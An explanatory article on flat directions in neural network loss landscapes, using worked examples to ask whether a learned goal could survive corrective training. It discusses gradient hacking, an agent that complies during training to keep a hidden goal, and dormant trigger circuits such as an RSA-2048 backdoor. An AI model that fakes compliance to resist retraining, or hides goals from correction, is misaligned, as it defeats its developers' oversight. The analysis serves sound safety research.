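# Flat directions in the loss landscape and the survival of learned goals under training

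## The question and the basic objection

A neural network turns an input into an output using adjustable numbers called weights. A large language model can have more than a hundred billion of them. Training adjusts the weights to improve the network's performance on a set of examples. It soon settles the combinations of weights that strongly affect performance, but leaves a great many others, which hardly affect it, roughly where they were. Researchers often picture the error as a landscape, where each setting of the weights is a point and the error is its height, and they call the combinations that hardly change the error flat directions.

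Suppose a network has learned a goal its developers did not intend, and they train it further to remove that goal. The question for AI safety is whether something that bears on the goal could lie along flat directions, where further training would not change it, and still affect what the network does. The idea is a hypothesis, and the evidence on it is mostly indirect.

### Loss, gradient and curvature

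The loss is the number that training lowers, a measure of the network's error averaged over the training data. Take a model with only two weights, w₁ and w₂, and the loss

L = (w₁ − 1)²

This loss is zero when w₁ equals 1, whatever the value of w₂. The gradient lists the slope for each weight, which is 2(w₁ − 1) for w₁ and 0 for w₂. At each step, gradient descent multiplies each slope by a small number, the learning rate, and subtracts the result from the weight. If w₁ starts at 3 and w₂ at 5, with a learning rate of 0.1, the slopes are 4 and 0, so the first step moves w₁ to 2.6 and leaves w₂ at 5. Each later step reduces the remaining distance between w₁ and 1 by a fifth. After twenty steps, w₁ is about 1.02 and w₂ is still exactly 5.

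Curvature measures how fast the slope changes along a direction. In the example it is 2 along w₁ and 0 along w₂. At w₁ = 1 the slope is zero along both, but changing w₁ slightly raises the loss and changing w₂ does not, so a zero slope is not enough to show that a direction is flat. For a model with many weights, the curvatures form a matrix called the Hessian. Its eigenvalues give the curvature along a set of perpendicular directions, most of which are mixtures of many weights. An eigenvalue near zero indicates a direction that is flat or nearly flat close to the current weights.

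### Three kinds of flatness

Directions can be flat for different reasons, and the reason decides whether anything placed there could have an effect.

Moving a network's weights along a symmetry direction leaves its output unchanged on every possible input. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) surveys many examples. One involves the ReLU, a common type of artificial neuron that passes on a positive signal unchanged and outputs zero otherwise. If all the weights leading into such a neuron are multiplied by 3 and the weights leading out of it are divided by 3, the changes cancel. The same is true for any positive factor, so the equivalent settings form a continuous curve. The attention mechanism of language models has a larger family of equivalent settings, because an invertible change to one of its weight matrices (the "query") can be undone in another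 (the "key"). Swapping two neurons together with their connections also preserves the function, but it produces a separate copy of the network elsewhere in weight space and does not by itself supply a direction to move in. *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) calls networks in general "degenerate" because many different settings of the weights implement the same function.

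A data-dependent flat direction leaves outputs unchanged on the training inputs but may change them on other inputs. Zhao and colleagues define such symmetries relative to a batch of data, with no guarantee that they hold outside it. The two-weight model becomes an example once it has inputs. Suppose it takes two numbers, x₁ and x₂, and outputs w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and every training example has x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0 and the correct answer 1. The squared error is then (w₁ − 1)², which doesn't depend on w₂ because w₂ is always multiplied by zero during training. But on the input x₁ = 0, x₂ = 1, the output is w₂.

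Whether a direction is flat depends on the data used to measure the loss. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) presents a method for finding directions along which one can remove parameters on some inputs, which makes those directions degenerate over those inputs. The same directions may be necessary on other inputs, which still supply a gradient. A direction has no gradient throughout training only if it is flat over the whole training set.

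Nearly flat directions have a low but non-zero average curvature, so gradient descent moves weights along them slowly. Trained networks normally have many of them. *Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning* (Arjevani, 2026) describes a persistent pattern of a large bulk of eigenvalues near zero and a few isolated outliers. *Why SGD is not Brownian Motion* (2026) reports the same pattern in a GPT-style language model small enough for a full Hessian analysis. The model was trained on a simple letter-shifting task with text from Shakespeare, and its largest eigenvalue is about 217, while most are near zero. Earlier work reviewed in *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could* (2026) also found that gradients concentrate in the few outlier directions, so they are small along the bulk directions.

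An eigenvalue near zero does not show which kind of flatness produced it. Very large models also may not be at a minimum of the loss. *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale* (2026) estimated the spectrum of OpenAI's 120-billion-parameter open-weight model on a small public text dataset and found extremely large negative eigenvalues. The paper interprets these as a sign that directions of steep descent remain, but treats the result as only indicative because the researchers did not know how OpenAI trained the model or on what data.

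### Gradient hacking and goal-relevant information

The concern about goals grew out of a hypothesis called gradient hacking, in which a network acts to steer how training changes it. The essay *Gradient hacking* defines this as a model using knowledge about possible courses of training to influence its own training over the medium term, where the training algorithm does not use that knowledge when it chooses updates. The influence could matter even if it lasted only until developers deployed the model. Some writers now use the term more loosely. For example, *Did Claude 3 Opus align itself via gradient hacking?* discusses whether a language model made by Anthropic strengthened its own good motives by explaining them at length during training, and concludes that any such effect was mostly unintentional.

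*Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019) gives a toy example of why a network would resist training. An agent moves around a three-by-three grid for five episodes, and only the first two are training. Training rewards it for reaching corner A, but it has learned the goal of reaching corner B as often as possible across all five episodes. If the agent goes to B in the first episode, training changes it to go to A from then on, so it reaches B only once. If it goes to A in both training episodes, training leaves it unchanged and it can reach B in the remaining three. An agent that understood this would achieve its own goal more often by going to A during training.

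*Risks from Learned Optimization* also considers an agent that complies consistently. Its goal becomes "largely irrelevant to its outputs", so little selection pressure acts on the goal, and it may end up locked in, apart from random drift and any tendency of training to favour simpler or faster computations. In terms of weights, this describes a data-dependent flat direction. If the agent aimed for some corner C instead of corner B, it would still walk to A during training. But a change that made the agent care only about the current episode would alter its behaviour in training at once. Moving along a flat direction could therefore change which long-range aim the agent has, but not the planning that makes it comply.

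A learned drive that resisted change would thus need some part of itself that gradient descent does not change. That part need not be a complete goal. The question arises as long as a flat direction holds goal-relevant information, meaning any weight setting that would change what the network pursues on some input. A single weight that makes the agent favor B or C would count, even if nothing had put it there on purpose.

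### Why a subnetwork cannot shield itself

The case against a protected part rests on how gradient descent computes its updates. For each batch of examples, a backward pass computes the slope of the loss for every weight that has a differentiable connection to the output. The algorithm then changes all of those weights in the same step, each in proportion to its effect on the loss. Suppose that a subnetwork H interferes with another part of the network, X, and that the interference raises the loss. The update alters H's internal computation, its inputs, its connections to X, X's response to H, and X's influence on the output. H cannot protect its own weights because they are updated along with the others. *Towards Deconfusing Gradient Hacking* reaches the same conclusion, that the weights of such a subnetwork also belong to the model and drift with the rest. This problem arose there in an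 attempt to design a stable subnetwork by hand.

Threatening to fail does not help a network preserve its objective, because each training update depends only on the local slope of the loss. The alignment researcher Evan Hubinger proposed that a network might check whether its objective had changed and fail badly if it had, so that gradient descent would steer away from the change. *Thoughts on gradient hacking* objects that a sharp threshold for failure does not affect the slope before training crosses it. Training therefore keeps moving towards the threshold until one of its finite steps crosses it. If failures then recur, training tends to weaken the network's commitment to failing or its ability to notice the change.

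Other training methods would be easier to exploit. A genetic algorithm keeps any variant whose overall score is good enough, so a harmful component can survive for a long time alongside useful ones. The argument also assumes that the training data are fixed in advance. In reinforcement learning, a network learns from the results of its own actions, so its behaviour affects its later training data.

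Flat directions are an exception even for ordinary gradient descent. Every connected weight is subject to the gradient, but the slope may be tiny. In a very flat and badly conditioned region, where curvature differs enormously between directions, a structure that training would eventually remove could last for an entire training run. This is because the most sharply curved direction limits the learning rate for all the others. In the Shakespeare model, the largest curvature is 217, so plain gradient descent becomes unstable at learning rates above about 0.009. At that rate, a direction with a curvature of 0.001 would take about 75,000 steps to cover half the distance to its minimum. Optimisers that correct for curvature would need fewer steps. However, *Towards Deconfusing Gradient Hacking* points out that developers often stop training very large models before they converge, because that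 makes better use of computing power.

### The objection

A learned goal that survives training because it lies along a flat direction seems unable to influence what the network does. The direction gets no gradient because moving the weights along it does not change the network's behaviour in training. If the goal did affect that behaviour, the loss would change and training would change the goal.

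For symmetry directions the objection is decisive. Rescaling a neuron's weights by 3 or by 300 gives the same function on every input, so the position along that curve cannot affect what the present network pursues. (It might affect how the network changes under later training, which is a separate matter.)

The objection holds only partly for directions that are nearly flat. Near a minimum, moving a distance d along a direction of curvature h raises the loss by about ½hd². With h = 0.001, a move of 1 raises the loss by 0.0005 and a move of 10 raises it by 0.05, so low curvature guarantees a small change in loss only for modest moves. The loss is also an average over training examples, so a weight setting that matters greatly on one example in a million barely changes it.

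The first step of the objection is also slightly imprecise, because outputs can change while the loss does not. Zhao and colleagues give an example from self-supervised learning in which the loss depends only on the inner products between a linear network's outputs for pairs of inputs. Rotating all the outputs together changes them but preserves their inner products, so the loss stays the same.

Data-dependent flat directions open the widest gap, because a change to the weights can have no effect on the training inputs and still affect other inputs. *Towards Deconfusing Gradient Hacking* illustrates this with two hypothetical networks that classify MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The first classifies the digits perfectly and leaves its spare weights idle. The second classifies them just as well but also checks whether the input contains the solution to RSA-2048, a famously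 hard factoring problem, and if it does, outputs a plan for destroying the world. Both have the same training loss. The second network has a dormant circuit, a part that could compute something but does not affect outputs on the training inputs. The technical appendix to *Did Claude 3 Opus align itself via gradient hacking?* explains that dormancy can stop the gradient directly, because a ReLU neuron that is inactive on a given input passes no gradient back on that input.

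Researchers disagree about whether real training leaves room for such circuits. In a reply quoted in *Thoughts on gradient hacking*, Hubinger expects a deceptive model to have a practically perfect loss, so that only the built-in biases of training and random drift would act on its hidden traits. The essay questions whether this case is relevant, because advanced systems will train in environments too complex for a perfect score and developers can always set harder tasks. But a data-dependent direction can be flat without a perfect score. In the two-weight model, w₂ was as flat at the start, when w₁ was 3 and the loss was 4, as it was at the end. Harder tasks would help only if they included inputs on which w₂ made a difference.

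A more serious difficulty is how anything of interest would get into such a direction. Gradient descent did not produce the 5 in w₂, which was there at the start. *Towards Deconfusing Gradient Hacking* describes a malicious dormant subnetwork as unlikely, partly because the gradient cannot be relied on to form one. The contents of a flat direction would have to come from the initial weights, from earlier training on other inputs, or from side effects of changes that training made for other reasons. Regardless of its origin, the 5 is the model's entire output for the input x₁ = 0, x₂ = 1.

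## What gradient descent leaves unchanged: worked examples

In the two-weight model, w₂ stayed at 5 because the slope of the loss with respect to w₂ was zero at every step. Models this small can be solved exactly, and the solutions show how long a starting value lasts under training and how it can affect the model in the meantime.

### Curvature and the speed of change

Close to a minimum, a smooth loss is approximately quadratic. If θ stands for the weights, measured from the minimum, and H for the Hessian, the loss above its lowest value is

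L(θ) = ½ θᵀHθ

and its gradient is Hθ. Gradient flow is an idealised form of gradient descent with infinitely small steps, in which the weights move continuously at the rate −Hθ. *Understanding Gradient Descent Through the Training Jacobian* (Belrose and Scherlis, 2024) gives the solution, and looks for a counterpart in a small trained network:

θ(t) = exp(−Ht) θ(0)

This matrix equation splits into a separate equation for each eigenvector of H. The component of the weights along an eigenvector with curvature h shrinks in proportion to e^(−ht). By time 5, a component with curvature 1 has shrunk by more than 99%, and one with curvature 0.01 has shrunk by about 5%. A component with zero curvature has not changed, because e⁰ is 1. Ordinary gradient descent with learning rate η multiplies each component by (1 − ηh) at every step, so it also leaves a component with zero curvature unchanged.

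For a linear model with squared loss, the loss is exactly quadratic, so gradient descent never changes the weights' component along a zero-curvature direction. Advani and Saxe (2017), in *High-dimensional dynamics of generalization error in neural networks*, call the set of such directions a "frozen subspace". It always exists when there are fewer training examples than weights. For example, a linear model with 1,000 weights, one output and 600 examples has at least 400 frozen directions. The same reasoning applies to a network whose first layer stays random while only its output weights train. Once the hidden neurons outnumber the examples, each extra neuron adds a frozen direction.

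Advani and Saxe also solve the case in which the training answers contain random errors. The value along a direction with low curvature then drifts slowly towards one that fits the errors, and the lower the curvature, the further that endpoint tends to be from the correct value. Given enough time, training therefore replaces the initial value along a nearly flat direction with one that fits the errors, but it never changes the value along an exactly flat direction.

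In a deep network, the Hessian changes as the weights move, so a direction that is flat at the start of training may not be flat later.

### A weight that the training data never use

Take a linear model with three weights and the output w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃. It trains on two examples, the input (1, 0, 0) with the correct answer 2 and the input (0, 1, 0) with the correct answer −1. If the loss on each example is half the squared error, the average is

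L = ¼(w₁ − 2)² + ¼(w₂ + 1)²

The third weight is missing from this formula because x₃ is zero in both examples. The curvature is ½ along w₁ and w₂ and 0 along w₃. Suppose the weights start at 0, 0 and 5 and the learning rate is 0.1. Each step moves w₁ and w₂ 5% of their remaining distance to the minimum. After 100 steps they are about 1.99 and −0.99, while w₃ is still 5.

On the input (0, 0, 1), the model outputs 5, as the two-weight model did on its unused input. The weight w₃ also affects the output on inputs that partly resemble the training data. For example, (1, 0, 1) adds the unused feature to a familiar input, and the model outputs about 7. If w₃ were zero, it would output about 2.

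Gradient descent often leaves a combination of weights unchanged. Suppose the second training input is (0, 1, 1) instead of (0, 1, 0). The last two features now always appear together in training, so the loss has the same slope with respect to w₂ and w₃ at every step, and their difference cannot change. From starting values of 0 and 5, training takes them to −3 and 2, which add up to the correct answer, −1, and still differ by 5. On (0, 0, 1) the model outputs 2, whereas a model that had started with both weights at zero would output −0.5. Checking which individual weights changed is therefore a poor test of what survived training, because here every weight changed and the starting values still affect the behaviour.

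The same thing can happen inside a deep network, where each layer's inputs are the outputs of the layer before. *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* shows that if a layer's outputs obey a fixed linear relation on every training input, there is one flat direction for each neuron in the next layer. One such relation in a layer that feeds 1,000 neurons therefore leaves 1,000 directions flat. In real networks the relations hold only approximately, so the directions are nearly flat. The paper acknowledges that weights in these directions could affect outputs on inputs outside the training distribution, though weight decay tends to shrink those weights.

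In simple models, the part of the weights that training leaves frozen measurably affects performance on new inputs. *Minnorm training* (2018) discusses linear networks with too few examples to determine all their weights, where error on new data grows with the size of the initial weights. Removing the frozen part by hand eliminates this dependence. This supports the claim that frozen weights influence behaviour. But the initial weights in these models are random, so the frozen part is noise, and the result is no evidence that frozen weights would hold anything organised.

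### When the unused input turns up occasionally

A large training set may contain a few examples of almost anything. Let the input (0, 0, 1) make up a fraction p of the training data, with the correct answer 0. This adds ½pw₃² to the average loss, so the curvature along w₃ is p, and each step of gradient descent on the full dataset changes the weight to

w₃ ← (1 − ηp) w₃

With a learning rate of 0.1, the share of w₃ that survives 100,000 steps is about e^(−10,000p). If the input is one example in a million, 99% survives and w₃ ends at 4.95. At one in ten thousand, 37% survives, and at one in a thousand, less than 0.01% does. Halving w₃ takes about 7/p steps, or 7 million for the one-in-a-million input.

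With w₃ at 5, the loss on the rare input is 12.5, but the input has a frequency of one in a million, so it adds only 0.0000125 to the average loss. The curvature is p times the square of x₃, the strength of the feature, so the weight would decay a hundred times faster if the rare input were (0, 0, 10).

Real training estimates the gradient from small batches, which makes the decay uneven. With one example per step, about 90% of runs of 100,000 steps never include the one-in-a-million input, and w₃ stays at exactly 5. Most of the other runs include it once, which reduces w₃ to 4.5. With batches of 1,000, the input appears about 100 times in a run, but averaging over the batch divides its effect by 1,000, so each appearance reduces w₃ by only 0.01%. Averaged over many runs, w₃ falls by 1% in both cases.

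If developers discovered the rare input and trained on it alone, w₃ would shrink by 10% per step and fall below 0.05 within 50 steps. The equivalent for a learned goal would be to find the situations where the goal changes the network's behavior and train on those. A flat direction doesn't prevent this training, but it doesn't help developers find those situations either.

### Symmetry directions and later learning

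Symmetry directions behave differently, because no input can reveal what they contain. Tran, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Conservation Laws for Modern Neural Architectures*, illustrate this with the model f = abx, which multiplies its input by two weights in succession. Doubling a and halving b leaves the output unchanged for every x. Let G be the slope of the loss with respect to the product ab. By the chain rule, the slope for a is Gb and the slope for b is Ga, so under gradient flow

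d(a² − b²)/dt = 2a(−Gb) − 2b(−Ga) = 0

The imbalance a² − b² therefore keeps its starting value whatever the training data are. *Neural Mechanics* (2020) compares such constants to the conserved quantities that Noether's theorem derives from symmetries in physics, and notes that this kind of rescaling confines the weights to a hyperbola. *An Equivariance Toolbox for Learning Dynamics* (2025) explains that the imbalance stays constant because, under gradient flow, the weights always move at right angles to the direction in which the symmetry would move them.

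Finite steps break the rule slightly. For this model, one step of gradient descent multiplies the imbalance by exactly 1 − η²G². The imbalance therefore shrinks at each step by a fraction proportional to the square of the learning rate, and it stops shrinking when the model fits its data and G reaches zero. *Symmetries, flat minima, and the conserved quantities of gradient flow* (2022) gives a similar bound for two-layer linear networks. Tran and colleagues checked the rule in larger networks, including language models with the Qwen-3 architecture and image classifiers, and found that the drift grew with the number of steps times the square of the learning rate.

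The imbalance affects how the model learns, though not what it currently outputs. Under gradient flow, the product ab changes at the rate −G(a² + b²). The settings a = 1, b = 1 and a = 10, b = 0.1 both have the product 1 and compute the same function, but a² + b² is 2 in the first and about 100 in the second. Suppose both models are trained to output 2 when x is 1, with a learning rate of 0.01. The model that started at (1, 1) outputs 1.02 after one step and needs about 130 steps to reach 1.99, while the model that started at (10, 0.1) outputs 2.0002 after one step.

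A learning rate of 0.1 would be too high for training to settle at (10, 0.1). In *Symmetry Breaking at the Edge of Stability via Central Flow Analysis*, Elosegui Borras and Arvanitidis (2026) study training with steps so large that the weights oscillate. The oscillations reduce the imbalance, and training can settle only where a² + b² is at most 2/η, where η is the learning rate. For a product of 1 and a learning rate of 0.1, this limits the imbalance to 19.9, so the original 99.99 would have to fall by about four-fifths. The remaining imbalance generally stays once the oscillations stop.

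Imbalance can also decide what a model learns about inputs that are missing from the new training data. Take the model f = a(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂), and consider three settings that all compute x₁ + x₂. Then train each of them to output 2 on the input (1, 0) and nothing else. The weight w₂ gets no gradient, but the output on (0, 1) is a times w₂, and a can change. The conservation law for a and w₁ gives the final values under gradient flow:

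| Starting a, w₁, w₂ | Output on (0, 1) before training | Output on (0, 1) after training |
|---|---|---|
| 10, 0.1, 0.1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1.41 |
| 0.1, 10, 10 | 1 | 2.00 |

All three models start as the same function and train on the same example, but they end up giving different answers to another input. Neither the training nor any earlier test could have told them apart on that input. *Get rich quick* (Kunin, Raventós et al., 2024) proves a general version of this result for one hidden neuron. When many solutions fit the data, the imbalance sets the trade-off between finding the solution with the smallest weights and preserving the model's initial direction. The paper also varies the imbalance in a wide two-layer ReLU network that learns to imitate a narrower one. The hidden neurons line up closely with those of the narrower network when the overall scale is small and the output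 weights are larger, but they do not line up at all when the input weights are larger.

A model's position along a symmetry direction could therefore influence how far a correction to a learned goal spreads. Training the model to double one answer also doubles the other in the setting (0.1, 10, 10), but changes only the trained answer in the setting (10, 0.1, 0.1). The imbalance would obstruct some corrections and help others, so nothing in the example makes it favour the survival of a goal.

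Only some types of network have such constants. Tran and colleagues find one for each hidden unit of the SwiGLU layers common in current language models, and several for each attention head. They prove that networks with a single hidden layer of GELU or SiLU neurons, which are also common, have none. Their proofs cover individual blocks and do not easily extend to whole stacks of layers.

A symmetry also does not guarantee a conserved quantity. In *On Parameter Symmetries and Conservation Laws in Gradient Flow*, Nguyen and Montúfar (2026) count four independent symmetry directions but only three conserved quantities in a linear network with two layers of 2 × 2 weights. The direction without its own conserved quantity rotates both layers together. Training never pushes the weights directly along it, but a series of pushes in other directions can add up to a rotation, much as a driver can shift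 a car sideways by steering while moving back and forth.

### A circuit behind a closed gate

A dormant circuit can be inactive because its output passes through a weight of zero. Let a network's output be that of its main part plus

a g(x; u)

where g is a circuit with internal weights u, and a is a single weight that acts as a gate. If a is zero, the circuit adds nothing. The slope for u contains a as a factor, so it is zero too, and u does not change however large the remaining error is.

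Gradient descent can still change the gate itself. The gate's slope is the average, over the training examples, of the network's error times the circuit's output. It is non-zero whenever the two are correlated, meaning that adding or subtracting some of the circuit's output would bring the answers closer to the correct ones. The gate then opens, and from the next step u has a gradient as well.

Engineers use this arrangement deliberately. *Adding Conditional Control to Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2023) introduced ControlNet, which attaches a trainable copy of part of an image generator through layers whose weights all start at zero. The generator's output is therefore unchanged at the first training step. *Generative Models* (2026) explains that the design can still learn because the gradient of a zero weight depends on the signal coming into it, not on the weight's own value. *UniControl*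 (2023), a later system based on ControlNet, includes an analysis of the weights behind the zero layer, whose gradient is zero until that layer's first update and non-zero afterwards.

A small example shows that opening a gate can leave the circuit behind it almost unchanged. Let the circuit be g = u₁x₁ + u₃x₃, with u₁ and u₃ both 5, and let the only training input be (1, 0, 0). The main part of the network outputs 1, but the correct answer is 1.5. Assume that only the circuit and its gate, a, can change. With a learning rate of 0.01, the first step moves a from 0 to 0.025 and leaves u₁ unchanged. Training ends with a at about 0.1 and u₁ at about 5.001. The weight u₃ is still exactly 5, because x₃ was always zero. On the input (0, 0, 1), the circuit contributed nothing before training and now contributes 0.5. Training opened the gate because the circuit's response to x₁ reduced the error,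 but the open gate also lets its response to x₃ affect the output.

The gate stays closed if the network has no error left on any training example, or if the error and the circuit's output happen to cancel on average. In the one-neuron model of Kunin and colleagues, where the neuron's output weight acts as the gate, points where they cancel are saddle points, so a slight disturbance can set training in motion. If a shifts slightly from zero, u gets a gradient that makes the circuit more useful, which opens the gate further. Zero error on every training example would remove that pressure. But while the gate is closed, the circuit has no effect on any input, including off-distribution ones, so a goal stored there would be safe from training but also irrelevant to the network's behaviour.

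### A neuron that never fires in training

A ReLU neuron can be silent on all the training inputs and still respond to others. Add one to the three-weight model, contributing

10 × max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1.5)

to the output. On each of the original training inputs, (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), the sum inside the brackets is −0.5, so the neuron outputs zero. Its outgoing weight has no gradient because there is no signal to multiply. Its incoming weights and threshold have none because an inactive ReLU passes no gradient back. This holds however large the error on the training data is. The equations of Kunin and colleagues for two-layer networks imply the same thing, since the update to each neuron adds up contributions only from the examples that activate it.

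On the input (1, 1, 0), the sum is 0.5 and the neuron adds 5 to the output. Both features appeared in training, but never together. A purely linear model's output on this input would be w₁ + w₂, which the two training examples determine. When a model has neurons that switch on and off, training can therefore fail to change its responses to new combinations of familiar features, as well as to features that never occurred.

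A neuron that is inactive on the training inputs can escape training and still affect behaviour, contrary to the objection that nothing can do both. Its slope is zero on those inputs, which protects it from gradient updates, but it can still respond to other inputs. A closed gate differs because it blocks its circuit on every input, and the gate's own slope is usually not zero.

The neuron's protection has limits. Its threshold of 1.5 could fall to 1 without affecting the training outputs, but below 1 the neuron would start to fire in training. In a deep network, changes in earlier layers can also make it fire, even if its own weights stay fixed. If x₁ were the output of an earlier layer, and training raised it from 1 to 2 on the first training input, the sum would become 0.5. The neuron would then add 5 to the answer on that input and receive a gradient. Later layers can change too, so the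 same output from the neuron might come to affect the network's answer differently.

Many current language models also use smooth neurons, which are never exactly flat. At an input of −5, the slope of GELU is about −0.000007 and that of SiLU about −0.027. If the input to either type of neuron is strongly negative on all the training data, the loss is nearly flat with respect to the neuron's weights, and training changes them slowly for as long as some error remains.

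### The cases compared

The table assumes plain gradient descent, without weight decay or the noise of small batches.

| Case | Does training leave it unchanged? | Can it affect behaviour, and when? |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on a feature absent from training (w₃) | Yes, exactly | Yes, on any input that contains the feature |
| Weight on a rare training input | Only for a time; it shrinks by a fraction ηp per step | Yes, on that input, until the weight has decayed |
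| Imbalance between a and b in f = abx | Yes under gradient flow; finite steps reduce it | Not at present, on any input; it affects the speed and spread of later learning |
| Circuit behind a closed gate (a = 0) | Its internal weights, yes; the gate moves if the circuit's output correlates with the error | Only after the gate opens |
| ReLU neuron inactive on all training inputs | Yes, until a change elsewhere in the network activates it in training | Yes, on any input that activates it, including new combinations of familiar features |

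## What else moves weights along flat directions

Developers usually train language models with AdamW, an optimiser that rescales each weight's gradient and applies weight decay, which shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step. They estimate gradients from batches of examples, which adds noise. A weight can therefore change even when its average gradient is zero, and change quickly even when its gradient is tiny.

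### Weight decay on an unused weight

At each step, AdamW replaces a weight w with

(1 − ηλ)w − η m / (√v + ε)

Here η is the learning rate, λ sets the decay strength, and m and v are running averages of the weight's gradient and its square. The tiny constant ε prevents division by zero. If the gradient is always zero, only the first term remains, and after t steps the weight keeps a fraction e^(−ηλt) of its starting value.

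The weight w₃ started at 5 and multiplied a feature that never appeared in training. With a weight decay of 0.1 and a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁴, 100,000 steps shrink it to about 5% of its starting value, or 0.25. With the same weight decay and a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, it keeps 99.99% of its starting value after 1,000 steps.

Published settings show the same gap between pre-training and later stages. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) and *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) both describe language models with about a billion weights. The table gives the formula's results for their settings, ignoring warm-up.

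| Run | Learning rate | Weight decay | Steps | Share of an unused weight left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training, *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* | 4 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.033 | 95,368 | 28% |
| Pre-training, *The Finetuner's Fallacy* | about 4 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.1 | about 48,000 | 15% |
| Fine-tuning, *The Finetuner's Fallacy*, per 1,000 steps | up to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁷ | 1,000 | 99.999999% |

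The fine-tuning stage in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* has 1,679 steps and a peak learning rate of 10⁻⁵. Even a weight decay of 0.1 would shrink an unused weight by less than 0.2% over those steps. Decay could therefore erase what was stored along a flat direction early in pre-training, but it barely changes what is there when post-training begins.

Unused weights are also fairly safe from weight decay at the end of pre-training, when the learning rate is low. The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes a run with a weight decay of 0.1 and a learning rate that falls from 5 × 10⁻⁴ to 5 × 10⁻⁶. Weight decay takes about 14,000 steps to halve an unused weight at the first rate and 1.4 million at the second.

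The same arithmetic applies to anything that is learned during training and then no longer used. Wang and Aitchison (2024) show in *How to set AdamW's weight decay* that AdamW's weights are a moving average of past updates, and that each update's contribution fades with a timescale of 1/(ηλ) steps. For a learning rate η of 3 × 10⁻⁴ and a weight decay λ of 0.1, the timescale is about 33,000 steps, so an update made 50,000 steps ago retains 22% of its original size.

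Longer training favours faster forgetting relative to the length of the run. Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025), in *Power Lines*, found that the forgetting timescale with the lowest loss was about 1.0 of the run for models trained on one token (a word or part of a word) per weight, and about 0.01 at 1,000 tokens per weight. With the rising and falling learning rate used in those experiments, an unused weight would keep about 61% of its initial value in the first case and less than a millionth in the second. Stronger decay may also become more common, since *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) reports that the weight-decay setting with the lowest pre-training loss can be higher than the usual 0.1.

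*Power Lines* acknowledges that the moving-average picture is limited because each new update depends on the current weights. If decay weakens something that still lowers the training loss, the gradient restores it. Forgetting can also be faster than decay alone predicts. In *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs*, Bergsma, Dey and Hestness (2025) tested finished models of up to 3.9 billion weights on their training batches, in order. AdamW's timescale largely determined which parts of the run a model retained best, while large changes to the momentum settings made little difference. But early batches had less influence than the moving average implied, apparently because later training had changed the loss surface.

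Some newer training recipes would slow the forgetting. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) proposes a weight decay that falls roughly as 1/t after an initial period. If the fraction removed at step t is c/t, a weight last updated at step t₀ keeps a fraction (t₀/t)^c of its size at step t. With c = 2, a weight last updated halfway through a run keeps a quarter of its size at the end, however long the run is. In *Optimizer Memory Schedules for Outscaling the Overtraining Axis*, Everett and Qiu (2026) found that the advantage of such a schedule over constant decay grows with the length of training, for optimisers that benefit from it.

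### Decay in circuits and symmetry directions

Weight decay also shrinks the imbalance a² − b² in the model f = abx, which gradient flow on the loss alone cannot change. The imbalance shrinks in proportion to e^(−2ηλt), while the data maintain the product ab. By the time an unused weight has decayed to 5% of its initial value, the imbalance has fallen to about 0.25% of its own. Long pre-training with decay therefore removes most of the hidden differences that could make two models with the same outputs learn differently later.

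Weight decay shrinks the output of a multilayer circuit faster than it shrinks a single weight, because the output depends on the product of weights from several layers. The dormant neuron that added 10 × max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1.5) would contribute 5 on the input (1, 1, 0). If its incoming weights, threshold and outgoing weight all shrink to 5% of their starting values, it contributes about 0.01. If the threshold is exempt from decay, the neuron outputs zero on that input once its incoming weights drop below 75% of their starting values. At a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁴ and a decay of 0.1, that takes about 9,600 steps.

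Not every weight decays, however. The first pre-training run in the table has no decay on the embeddings, the weights that represent each token at the model's input. If a token never occurs in training and its embedding has no other use, that embedding stays at its initial value. In some networks, which Wang and Aitchison analyse, multiplying all the weights by the same positive number leaves every output unchanged, so decay alone has no effect on the outputs. An unused weight in such a network loses influence only because the gradient restores other weights and not that one.

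### Adam and small gradients

AdamW takes its rescaling from an earlier optimiser, Adam. Dividing the average gradient by √v cancels most of its size, so a weight with a steady gradient moves by about η per step however small the gradient is. If the gradient is always one millionth and the learning rate η is 3 × 10⁻⁴, plain gradient descent takes 100 million steps to move the weight by 0.03, while Adam takes about 100, provided ε is much smaller than the gradient.

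This works only if the gradient is consistent. If its standard deviation across batches is σ and its mean μ is much smaller, Adam moves the weight in the useful direction by only about ημ/σ per step. When μ is a thousandth of σ, that adds up to 0.03 over 100,000 steps, while the random movement is typically about 0.09. The useful movement overtakes the random movement only after about a million steps.

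Averaging gradients over more steps can help bring out a weak gradient, and Everett and Qiu suggest that this is one reason longer runs might favour longer averages. In their model with 51 million weights, the best averaging window for Muon, an optimiser that rescales whole weight matrices, grew from 20 steps in the shortest runs to 640 in runs 128 times as long. A long run may therefore move weights along nearly flat directions in which a short run would leave them unchanged.

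A structure that survives only because its gradient is small would have less protection under a method that corrects for curvature. Newton's method divides the gradient along each direction by the curvature, commonly after adding a small constant δ to the curvature as a safeguard. On a quadratic loss, one such step covers a fraction h/(h + δ) of the distance to the minimum along a direction of curvature h. With δ = 0.0001, one step covers 91% of the distance when the curvature is 0.001. Plain gradient descent took about 75,000 steps to cover half the distance at that curvature in the language model trained on Shakespeare. With the same δ, a Newton step covers about 1% of the distance when the curvature is one millionth, and produces no movement when the curvature is zero.

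Preconditioning, the general name for such rescaling, can therefore speed up slow removal but can't supply a missing gradient. Even along nearly flat directions, noise limits how much it helps. Everett and Qiu cite a theoretical analysis in which an idealised Muon speeds up movement only along directions whose signal is large enough to detect at the given batch size. Along the others, it behaves like ordinary stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the small-batch form of gradient descent.

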